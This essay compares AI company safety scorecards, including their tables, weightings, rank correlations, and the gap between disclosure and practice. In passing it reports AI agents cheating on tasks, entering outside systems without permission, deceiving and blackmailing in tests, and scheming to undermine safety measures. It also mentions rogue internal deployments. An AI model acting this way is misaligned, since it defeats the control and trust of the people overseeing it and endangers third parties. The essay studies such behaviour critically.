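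The first version of the site, from 2024, drew detailed objections. One reader complained that it concentrated on AI systems escaping human control while claiming to cover extreme risks in general. It also marked companies down for releasing model weights even when a model posed little risk, which Stein-Perlman agreed was a flaw. On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a new scorecard with its content redone from scratch.

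The table shows how Anthropic got its 27% on AI Lab Watch in July 2025. Multiplying each category score by its weight gives the points in the last column.

| Category | What companies should do | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous abilities, and prepare to check how they behave when the stakes are high | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
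| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures to gain power | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | Do research on extreme risks, publish it and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop customers from using models to cause a catastrophe | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
| Extreme security | Prepare to protect weights and code from the world's most capable hackers | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
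| Sharing information on risks | Tell others about incidents, risks and abilities | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **27.47** |

Anthropic gets 78% of its points from testing and published research, which together have 41% of the weight. No company scored above 8% for either scheming or extreme security, which together have a third of the weight. This is a large part of why even the leader has only 27%.

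The weights have little effect on the results. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have 26% instead of 27%, Google DeepMind 20% instead of 21%, and OpenAI 15% instead of 17%. Meta and xAI, which had 5% and 3%, would tie at 4%. Giving less weight to scheming would still leave the same three companies far ahead of the rest. The individual scores are much harder to defend, since Stein-Perlman had to estimate them from what companies had made public.

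### A scorecard whose author doubted the numbers

Stein-Perlman acknowledged this weakness on the site, saying that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. In his post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

Readers asked why, in that case, the numbers were so prominent. He answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value. One of the site's designers added that without them readers would face a huge amount of prose. A table helps readers find where companies differ most.

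Another reader called it silly to put a percentage on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Anthropic's 27% is one person's estimate of how much of his own list the company has completed, so the objection is fair if someone reads the figure as a measure of how safe Anthropic is. The scores are much better at showing that one company has done several times as much as another than at separating 21% from 17%. SaferAI answers the question better for single criteria because it publishes a checklist for each, but its totals are just as hard to interpret.

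When Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, he wrote that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. Scores had moved little since July. On risk assessment, for example, Meta and xAI had both risen from 1% to 6%, and Anthropic had stayed at 44%.

His departure leaves two gaps. AI Lab Watch scored companies on whether they were preparing to protect their models from the most capable hackers. The AI Safety Index has no indicator for spending on that protection, and SaferAI scores only what companies promise about it. AI Lab Watch also separately scored companies on preparing to catch scheming models, especially those they use internally. This has become more pressing since METR's 2026 warning about rogue deployments inside the leading companies. The Index covers some of it under existential safety, but gives only one letter grade for that whole domain.

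### Promises, actions, or both

SaferAI rates companies' written commitments, while AI Lab Watch mainly rated their actions, including the quality of their tests. Two weeks after launching the new scorecard, Stein-Perlman argued in a post that companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims. The AI Safety Index covers both commitments and actions, with more weight on actions. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that even this broader score doesn't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

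SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI attributes the difference to what each rater looks at. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind does better outside the frameworks. On AI Lab Watch, it scored 29% for risk assessment to Meta's 1%, and 56% for safety research to Meta's 28%.

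Both raters can be right when this happens, because a company's promises can be much stronger or weaker than its testing. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers give a reason to trust conduct more when the two conflict. They found that leaders' reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice.

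## Which developers lag, and how steadily

The three raters use different methods but mostly find that the same companies lag. The table below shows their overall results for the nine developers in the Summer 2026 Index. Index scores can range from 0 to 4.3, and the number in brackets is the company's rank in that edition. For 2024, the table gives only the letter grade. A dash means the rater did not score the company.

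| Developer | Index 2024 | Index Summer 2025 | Index Winter 2025 | Index Summer 2026 | SaferAI July 2025 | SaferAI full study | AI Lab Watch July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.64 (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 35% | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2.10 (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.76 (3) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | F | 1.06 (5) | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) | 22% | 21% | 5% |
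| Z.ai | D | 0.62 (6) | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) | – | – | – |
| xAI | D- | 1.23 (4) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (7) | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) | – | – | see below |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (9) | – | – | – |

The scores in the full SaferAI study, by Stelling and colleagues, are within two points of those from July 2025, and the five companies come in the same order.

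### Three companies ahead, six behind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition of the Index. In the three editions since 2024, third place has led fourth by 0.53, 0.91 and 0.69 points. One step on the letter scale is about a third of a point, so Google DeepMind has been more than a step and a half ahead of the next company each time, a gap too large for a few reviewers to close by changing their minds.

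Whether the gap is growing depends on how one measures it. Cumming (2025), announcing the Winter 2025 edition for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, wrote that the top performers had widened the gap. The distance between third and fourth place had nearly doubled since Summer 2025, but the gap between the average scores of the top three companies and the other four had shrunk slightly, from 1.35 points to 1.25. The top three rose from an average of 2.17 to 2.35, while xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek rose from 0.82 to 1.10. By Summer 2026 the gap between the averages had grown to 1.49, almost entirely because the same four companies had fallen back to 0.83.

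SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, had the same top three, and TIME reported that Anthropic led with 2.2 out of 5. Google DeepMind fell behind Meta only when SaferAI began scoring frameworks alone. Even then the gap was two points, and it is one point in the full study. SaferAI's figures therefore give little support for moving Google DeepMind into the lagging group, but they are some evidence that its written promises are no better than Meta's.

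The evidence that the other six companies lag varies a lot in strength and is strongest for xAI. All three raters have scored xAI, and it came last of five on both SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's percentages. Meta has also lagged in all four editions of the Index and on AI Lab Watch, although SaferAI puts it in the middle.

Mistral has been in the Index only once, but SaferAI had already called its risk management "very weak" in 2024, two years before the Summer 2026 edition. Mistral disputes its last place. It said the Index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV.

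DeepSeek has come last or second to last in all three editions of the Index that included it. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also gave it 0% for planning and 0% for sharing information on risks. The low scores for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come only from the Index. Z.ai has been in all four editions and Alibaba Cloud in two, but the panels that scored them overlapped and mostly had few documents from either company to read. Alibaba Cloud's position is open to reasonable doubt in a way that xAI's is not.

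### Changes of rank, and why they mislead

In Summer 2026 xAI fell from fourth to seventh, the largest change of rank. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth, although its score fell. Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The changes in score were less symmetrical than the changes in rank. Meta gained 0.22 points and was the only one of the eight returning companies whose score rose. It would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the next company below it, Z.ai, had dropped to 0.88.

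xAI lost 0.52 points, which is a real drop by the Index's standards. DeepSeek lost slightly more, 0.55, but fell only one place because it had been second to last to begin with. News coverage concentrated on xAI. Axios, for example, picked out Meta and xAI as the companies that had changed places, and mentioned DeepSeek only among those with failing grades.

These jumps in rank were possible because the lower group's scores had been so close. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth. Of the five companies in that range, only Z.ai kept the same rank in the next edition.

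Over a longer period, Meta's progress looks more solid. It came last of six in 2024 with an F and now has a D+. xAI made a small gain and then lost it, rising from a D- in 2024 to a D in both 2025 editions before falling to an F. Neither company has come within half a point of the leading group.

### How closely the three raters agree

All three raters scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at almost the same time in mid-2025, so the similarity of the raters' rankings can be measured. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

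The rank correlation between two raters is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's ranks under the two raters.

| Company | Index rank | SaferAI rank | AI Lab Watch rank | Squared difference, Index and SaferAI | Squared difference, Index and AI Lab Watch | Squared difference, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
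| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum (S)** | | | | **6** | **4** | **6** |

With five companies, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. The correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 between the Index and SaferAI, 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 between the Index and AI Lab Watch, and 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. The average is 0.73.

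With only five companies, a correlation this high could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the Index's order, so a random order would agree with the Index at least as well as SaferAI does about 12% of the time.

Much of the agreement also comes from all three raters putting Anthropic first. Without Anthropic, the correlations for the other four companies fall to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4.

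Other small changes would raise the correlations. SaferAI put Meta two percentage points above Google DeepMind, a gap that different scores on a handful of its 65 criteria could reverse. If the two swapped places, SaferAI's correlation with each of the other raters would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. Ranks also don't show how far apart companies are. Google DeepMind scored four times as high as Meta on AI Lab Watch, and the calculation treats that lead the same as Meta's two-point lead on SaferAI.

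The formula also gives a correlation of 0.79 between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Index for the eight companies in both, but only 0.1 for the five below the leading group. Membership of the lower group has been very consistent, but a company's rank within that group in December 2025 barely predicted its rank the following July.

### Evidence the raters share

The raters would agree somewhat even if their judgement were poor, because they share material. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. One of the evidence sheets for its Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), also gives percentage scores for risk governance, with Anthropic at 48%, OpenAI at 38%, xAI at 23%, Google DeepMind at 16% and Meta at 15%. These are almost certainly SaferAI's scores at the time, because the criteria and the 25% weight for the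 whole group match SaferAI's, and SaferAI's full study gave Anthropic 49% and Meta 15% for the same dimension.

If so, reviewers could see another rater's marks when they chose their own grades, and those marks seem to have influenced them. On safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+. SaferAI's totals that month split the companies the same way, with 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 18% to 22% for the others. The Index's grades in that domain are therefore hardly independent of SaferAI's.

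For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute left all scoring to its panel, but the panel worked partly from evidence that SaferAI's researchers had thought important.

AI Lab Watch contributes less, since only one of the four existential safety indicators uses Stein-Perlman's list of published safety research. The Institute's staff have added newer papers and research from companies he had not covered to the list.

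Leaving out the shared domains doesn't change the Index's order. Without safety frameworks, the Summer 2025 scores, approximated from the published letter grades, are 2.77 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI, 1.85 for Google DeepMind, 1.22 for xAI and 1.01 for Meta. Because the order is unchanged, the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.7. The order also stays the same when existential safety is removed as well, so borrowed indicators can't be the main reason that the raters agree.

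A bigger problem is that all three raters depend mostly on what companies publish, so a company that publishes little will do badly with all three, whatever it does in private. All three are also concerned with catastrophic risk and expect companies to prepare for it in similar ways. The raters can therefore agree closely and still make the same mistake.

### Scorecards by other people

Scorecards from researchers with different criteria are a better check, although none of them covers all nine companies.

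In 2025 researchers scored sixteen companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies, all with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that had signed the commitments earlier tended to score higher.

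Meta is in the leading group on this measure, which weakens the case that it lags at everything. But the commitments covered more than the dangers the other raters care about most, so the result doesn't show that Meta matches Anthropic on those dangers. The study also can't show whether xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers lag, because none of them had made the commitments. It found that companies did especially badly at protecting their model weights, which agrees with AI Lab Watch, where Stein-Perlman had given none of them more than 5% for security against the most capable hackers.

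Before the Seoul commitments, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' published policies against 42 recommended practices. Google DeepMind got 75% and Meta 48%, and no company got more than 82%. Google DeepMind lost most of its marks because it had not yet published a policy on scaling up its models responsibly, and said only that it was preparing one. Meta did well on research into AI's risks. Google DeepMind also ranks above Meta in the Index and on AI Lab Watch, but below it in SaferAI's ratings.

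The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks the top companies very differently. IBM came first with 95 out of 100, while the five Frontier Model Forum members it covered, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were in the middle. The index measures disclosure of things like training data and computing power, and a company can be open about those without having any plan for a dangerous model. METR, for example, did not count IBM among the companies with a frontier safety framework. xAI was again at the bottom, tied at 14 out of 100 with Midjourney, which makes image generators. Because the index uses different criteria and is not particularly focused on catastrophe, this confirms xAI's position better than another low score from the first three raters would.

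Tests of models don't depend on what companies choose to publish. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The models differed widely, and those with openly released weights did worst. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all release models this way, so the result fits their low grades. But the result is about a type of model, so it doesn't establish that any one of the four takes less care than the others. Openly released models may also do worse because their makers have fewer ways to add safeguards after release.

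### Developers the ratings leave out

The Index, which selects companies mainly by their models' standing on the Arena leaderboard, doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon, though both are among the largest companies in AI. Stelling and colleagues give both companies 18%, the median of the twelve they scored, two points below Google DeepMind and two above xAI.

Microsoft's ratings vary too much between raters to call it either a leader or a laggard. It was in the top six for the White House commitments, but Stein-Perlman gave it 0% for sharing information on risks and 1% for planning. SaferAI's scores for it also varied by category. Microsoft got 28% for treating risks, one point more than Google DeepMind, but 7% for identifying them, which tied for last.

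SaferAI rates some companies well below xAI. Magic, a start-up, got 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Cohere's framework explicitly leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves, on the grounds that research on whether these would cause real harm is still immature. xAI comes last so often partly because raters usually compare it with the largest developers. Among all twelve companies with a framework, it ties with Nvidia for eighth place.

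Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute don't appear in any of the three ratings. They broke the same Seoul promise as Mistral, which has a failing grade. They have no grade because SaferAI had no framework of theirs to score, and the Index and AI Lab Watch didn't cover them.

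## Poor safety or poor disclosure: what a low grade measures

A developer can get a low grade because it takes few precautions or because it doesn't disclose the ones it takes. Raters can't watch a company at work, so they score whatever is public, such as its accounts of model tests or safety teams and its promises about the future. Information can get lost or distorted when the company describes its work, and again when a rater turns that description into a score.

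The Future of Life Institute says it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it calls its inability to verify companies' claims a significant limitation, given the stakes. At SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues write that they may underrate a company with strong internal practices and little paperwork, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but doesn't keep them.

### Precautions that companies don't publish

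The median company in SaferAI's study scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic's framework described such a position in detail, and three others mentioned something close to it. The other eight companies could still employ such an executive without mentioning the job in their frameworks.

Companies have reasons to disclose little, since details about security can help thieves and detailed promises can expose a company to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues answer that this legal exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They chose criteria covering practices that they think companies should make public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the score as a judgement on the framework, but a company's practice could still be better than its framework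 describes.

Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's first round of ratings but fell behind Meta in July 2025. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind objected that the report didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. The company was right, since SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and model cards. But those are public, so the objection shows only that SaferAI reads a narrow set of documents. It isn't evidence that Google DeepMind does good safety work in secret.

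Google DeepMind's biological safeguards are a better example of hidden practice from the same year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said in 2025 that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that safeguards made them safe to release. OpenAI and Anthropic each outlined how their classifiers, programs that screen a model's answers, block harmful ones, and published some evidence that they work. Google DeepMind used classifiers too, but its report didn't mention that they blocked harmful answers, let alone how reliably. A reader of the report alone couldn't tell whether the company had a good safeguard or none.

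### Promises that companies don't keep

xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, and then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above them, and the final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. Despite all this, xAI got the second-highest score of SaferAI's twelve companies for working out how risks could turn into harm, because its framework describes concrete scenarios.

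The leading companies also fall short of their promises. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges over the delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whistleblowing is one of the few areas in which the Index compares a company's policy with its record. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They found similar mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. A rater reading only the policies would have graded all four too generously.

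A company can also fulfill a weak safety commitment. It could define a capability threshold clearly but set it so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, or hire an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect either problem, because they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

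Published test results are more informative than promises, but they have weaknesses too. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman found poor support for companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Four companies soon stopped making this claim about biology, and their case for safety now depends on safeguards, which are harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

Almost no company gets an independent review of its evaluations. The Index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, ranked first, had "no independent audit" and Google DeepMind, ranked third, had "no formal audit". Even these companies' grades for risk assessment depend largely on what they report about themselves.

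Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment could encourage companies to write strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A high score from SaferAI can therefore overstate what a company does as easily as a low score can understate it, and part of the lead held by Anthropic and OpenAI may reflect better writing.

### The effect of ignoring the survey

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 ranked in the top five of the Index, and the four that didn't ranked in the bottom four. Those that answered averaged 1.83, and the others averaged 0.58. But Z.ai, the lowest scorer that answered, got 0.88, only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

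Part of the effect is built into the grading, since companies earn credit for participation under information sharing. If reviewers weighted that domain's ten indicators equally, raising a company from F to A on participation would add 0.4 to its domain score and about 0.07 to its overall score. xAI missed a D- by only 0.05, so returning the questionnaire could have spared it a failing grade.

The survey also gives reviewers material they can't get elsewhere, and we can guess how much this matters from two companies' scores. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that didn't respond for the Winter 2025 edition. In 2026 Meta responded and xAI stopped. Meta's score rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52, as one would expect if the survey mattered a lot.

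This explanation fits other companies' scores less well. Z.ai answered in 2026, but its score fell by 0.24. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's, even though DeepSeek probably had no earlier answers to lose, since only one of the three Chinese companies had responded in the winter.

The domain grades also suggest that xAI's missing survey answers explain only part of its fall. The Future of Life Institute lowered xAI's information sharing grade from a C in Winter 2025 to a D in Summer 2026, a drop of at least 0.7. Losing all the credit for participating in the survey would explain about 0.4 of that at equal weights. xAI also dropped from a D to an F in governance, where the missing answers on whistleblowing may have hurt it. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, which would have raised its grade whether or not it answered the survey.

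Declining the survey is weak evidence that a company is careless. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Axios that the growing number of responses "shows that they care". He also told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a response. But a company may ignore a 35-question survey because it has nothing good to report, because its lawyers object, or because it distrusts the sender. Meta didn't answer in one edition and did in the next, and its safety practices probably didn't change as abruptly as its willingness to respond.

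### Grades from an organisation that campaigns

A company could reasonably distrust the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the Index among its recent projects, alongside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Tegmark wants a regulator that would make companies prove their models safe before selling them, as drug makers must. Axios pointed out that several members of the grading panel share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, warned a UN conference about AI systems that deceive and blackmail in tests, just as the Summer 2026 edition came out.

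The Index also gives companies credit for agreeing with the Institute. They earn marks for endorsing the 2025 superintelligence statement, which the Institute recruited public figures to sign. Like survey participation, an endorsement reflects a company's relationship with the Institute's projects more than its precautions.

However, these two indicators can't explain the ranking. Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher than Meta in Summer 2026, and the whole information-sharing domain accounts for at most 0.28 of that gap. Both companies answered the survey, so participation doesn't account for any of it. Strict grading alone also wouldn't put one company above another, because a panel that is too worried about AI would grade every company harshly, including the leaders. The best grade of C+ is consistent with that.

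Personal favouritism doesn't fit the results either. Elon Musk supported the Institute in its early years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), but his company xAI now has a failing grade. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, which they ranked first, for its military work and its retreat from its pause commitment.

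Another of the ten indicators introduces a subtler bias that is harder to dismiss. It measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a company whose leaders honestly doubt those risks loses marks for saying so, even if it tests its models carefully. Companies like Anthropic, whose leaders talk about the danger in the same terms as the panel, have an advantage. This also makes it harder to explain the lag by leaders' disbelief, because the link between disbelief and low grades may be partly a product of the scoring.

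### How companies have answered

Companies have said little about their grades in public, and their replies rarely address the evidence. After the Winter 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies", which The Philadelphia Inquirer described as an apparently automated response. The other six companies didn't comment immediately, though The American Bazaar later quoted OpenAI as saying it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help advance industry standards.

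Mistral made a more substantial objection, telling Axios that the Index penalises open models, which Mistral's customers can download, adapt and fit with whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on this because anyone can examine them.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One of the nine for current harms covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, or further training. A company that releases its model's weights can hardly prevent this. With equal weighting, though, the indicator is worth no more than about 0.07 points overall, and Mistral finished 0.14 behind DeepSeek. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Releasing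 a model's weights also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, as Meta did while it was giving away Llama.

None of these replies identifies a factual mistake in a grade, although both raters publish their evidence. That is some reason to trust the raters' reading of the documents, but it isn't evidence about practices the documents leave out.

### Whether grades predict conduct

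If low grades came only from poor disclosure, companies that publish little would do better in areas graded on outside evidence. The Index allows a rough test, because its grades for risk assessment depend mostly on what companies publish about their own testing, while its grades for current harms depend more on evidence from outsiders.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
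| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- |
| xAI | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do much better on current harms, where they are only one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reviewers said Alibaba Cloud's safety test results were stronger than they had expected. Poor disclosure may explain much of these two companies' low overall grades. xAI and Mistral fail on current harms as well, and Meta does worse there than on risk assessment, so poor disclosure is a much less convincing explanation for their low grades.

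On the grade-point scale, the average gap between the top three companies and the other six is about 2.0 points for risk assessment and 1.4 for current harms, a drop of a little over a quarter. This drop is not a clean estimate of how much of the lag is due to disclosure, because the two domains measure different things. A model can refuse rude or illegal requests on a standard test while its developer has no plan for a model that can help build a weapon. Reviewers described passing such tests as clearing "basic functionality". The largest companies may also lose points on current harms because having more users gives them more chances to end up in court.

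The Gray Swan tracker provides a second check. Whitehead reports that the seven models that cheated least on their tasks all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with cheating rates as low as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Open models from Z.ai, Nvidia and the Chinese developer Moonshot were among those that cheated most.

That agrees with the Index about the top two companies, but the results for Google DeepMind, which the Index ranks third, are mixed. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Yet two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attackers succeeded in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models. A company's models can behave very differently, and a company-wide grade doesn't show this.

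In summer 2026, agents from the four top-ranked developers in the Index, including fourth-placed Meta, entered outside computer systems during tests or training. If the grades were a forecast of which companies would lose control of their agents, they would seem to have been backwards.

But the leading companies also have more opportunities for this kind of accident. Suppose one company runs 10,000 risky tests with its agents and has three break-ins, while another runs 100 and has none. At the first company's rate, the second would expect 0.03 break-ins, so its clean record would be almost no evidence that it is careful. A company can also avoid accidents during hacking tests by not running any, though it may have one later with its customers.

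The leaders' models are also better at breaking into computer systems. In its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for under $50 a run. A less capable model with the same bad tendencies would mostly fail to break in, and its developer would have no incident to report.

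Outsiders also depend on companies to learn about accidents during the companies' own tests. Companies that monitor their agents and publish what they find will seem to have more accidents than companies that do neither. The Index's indicator for safety incidents has the same problem because it covers only publicly reported ones. Alibaba Cloud's record on that indicator includes an agent that acted without permission, and reviewers credited the company with addressing the incident properly.

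None of this excuses the break-ins, which are strong evidence that a high ranking doesn't show a company has its agents under control. The reviewers hadn't claimed that it did. For existential safety, the domain that includes monitoring a company's own models during internal use, they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. The break-ins are consistent with those low grades, and METR's warning about rogue deployments had covered the same four companies.

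### What a missing document shows

By June 2026, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety framework. Anyone can check this, but it is an inference that these companies don't test their models for dangerous abilities. All four got an F for risk assessment because reviewers had little or nothing of substance to assess. The reviewers had no results showing that the companies had tested badly.

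How much a company's silence shows about its safety work depends on how often careful companies publish. Suppose half of all developers test seriously for dangerous abilities, and four in five of those publish something about it. If a company has published nothing, the chance that it tests seriously is about 17%. If only one in five careful companies publishes, the chance is about 44%. Silence therefore shows less about companies in China, where developers answer to regulators more than to the public, than about companies in the United States, where publishing is normal. Mistral's silence also shows more than DeepSeek's, because Mistral broke a promise it made in Seoul.

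Raters have more evidence about xAI than its lack of disclosure. Its release of Grok 4 contradicted its own framework, and it fails on current harms, where outside evidence counts most. The conclusion that xAI takes fewer precautions than the leaders therefore depends less on what the company hasn't disclosed than the same conclusion about Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai does. Small differences in score aren't good evidence of a difference in safety, because disclosure alone could explain them. No rater can tell, for example, how much of the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reflects unpublished work.

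People with access to the companies could help show whether a low grade reflects poor safety or poor disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", who could compare what a company does with what it writes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, six American companies also agreed in September 2026 to have an outside party assess their safety practices. The assessors will report to a committee of each company's board, so raters may never see the results. The signatories include all five rated developers that already publish frameworks, but not Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, about which raters know the least.

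## Four explanations, and what cost can account for

Outsiders can't see why a company skipped a safety measure, but raters have recorded which measures each developer takes. The four possible explanations are disbelief, cost, ideology and weak organisation, and each should produce a different pattern of gaps. Cost is the easiest to test across all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, because some safety measures take an afternoon and others take months.

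### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the company skips | What it still does |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Measures against extreme risks, including free ones | Handles ordinary harms, such as scams and leaks of personal data |
| Cost | Expensive measures, and any that delay a release or help competitors | Takes cheap measures of every kind |
| Ideology | The particular safeguards and rules it objects to, whatever they cost | Takes measures it has no quarrel with, including expensive ones |
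| Weak organisation | No particular kind of measure, but its work is late, partial or irregular | Finishes what one person or team can do alone |

Some gaps fit two explanations equally well. A company might skip a human uplift trial because it doubts the danger or because it finds the trial too expensive. Whether the company takes cheap measures against extreme risks distinguishes the two, since a company that only wanted to save money would still take them.

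A company may lack a safety team because it doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe or because it is badly organised. Its handling of everyday harms can help tell these explanations apart. A badly run company should handle those harms badly too, while a well-run company that finds catastrophe far-fetched could still block scams.

Ideology and cost are hard to separate when a company releases its models' weights. It may object on principle to keeping models closed, but it also saves the expense of guarding them. Lobbying against safety laws fits disbelief, cost and ideology. It fits competition less well, because a company worried mainly about losing ground to competitors should be happy with a law that binds them too.

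### Thirteen measures, from cheap to expensive

Companies publish little about what safety measures cost them, but a few figures are available. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team has ten or more technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as users getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers on biology with those of 19 people with PhDs on one test and 12 on another, and it can reuse those human scores for later models. The longest continuous access any outside tester had to an OpenAI or Google DeepMind model before release was between two and three weeks.

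Anthropic (2026) provides the best evidence on the cost of a whole package of safeguards. Its announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy says it introduced its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But Anthropic is describing its own record, and a cost it finds reasonable could be too much for a smaller company.

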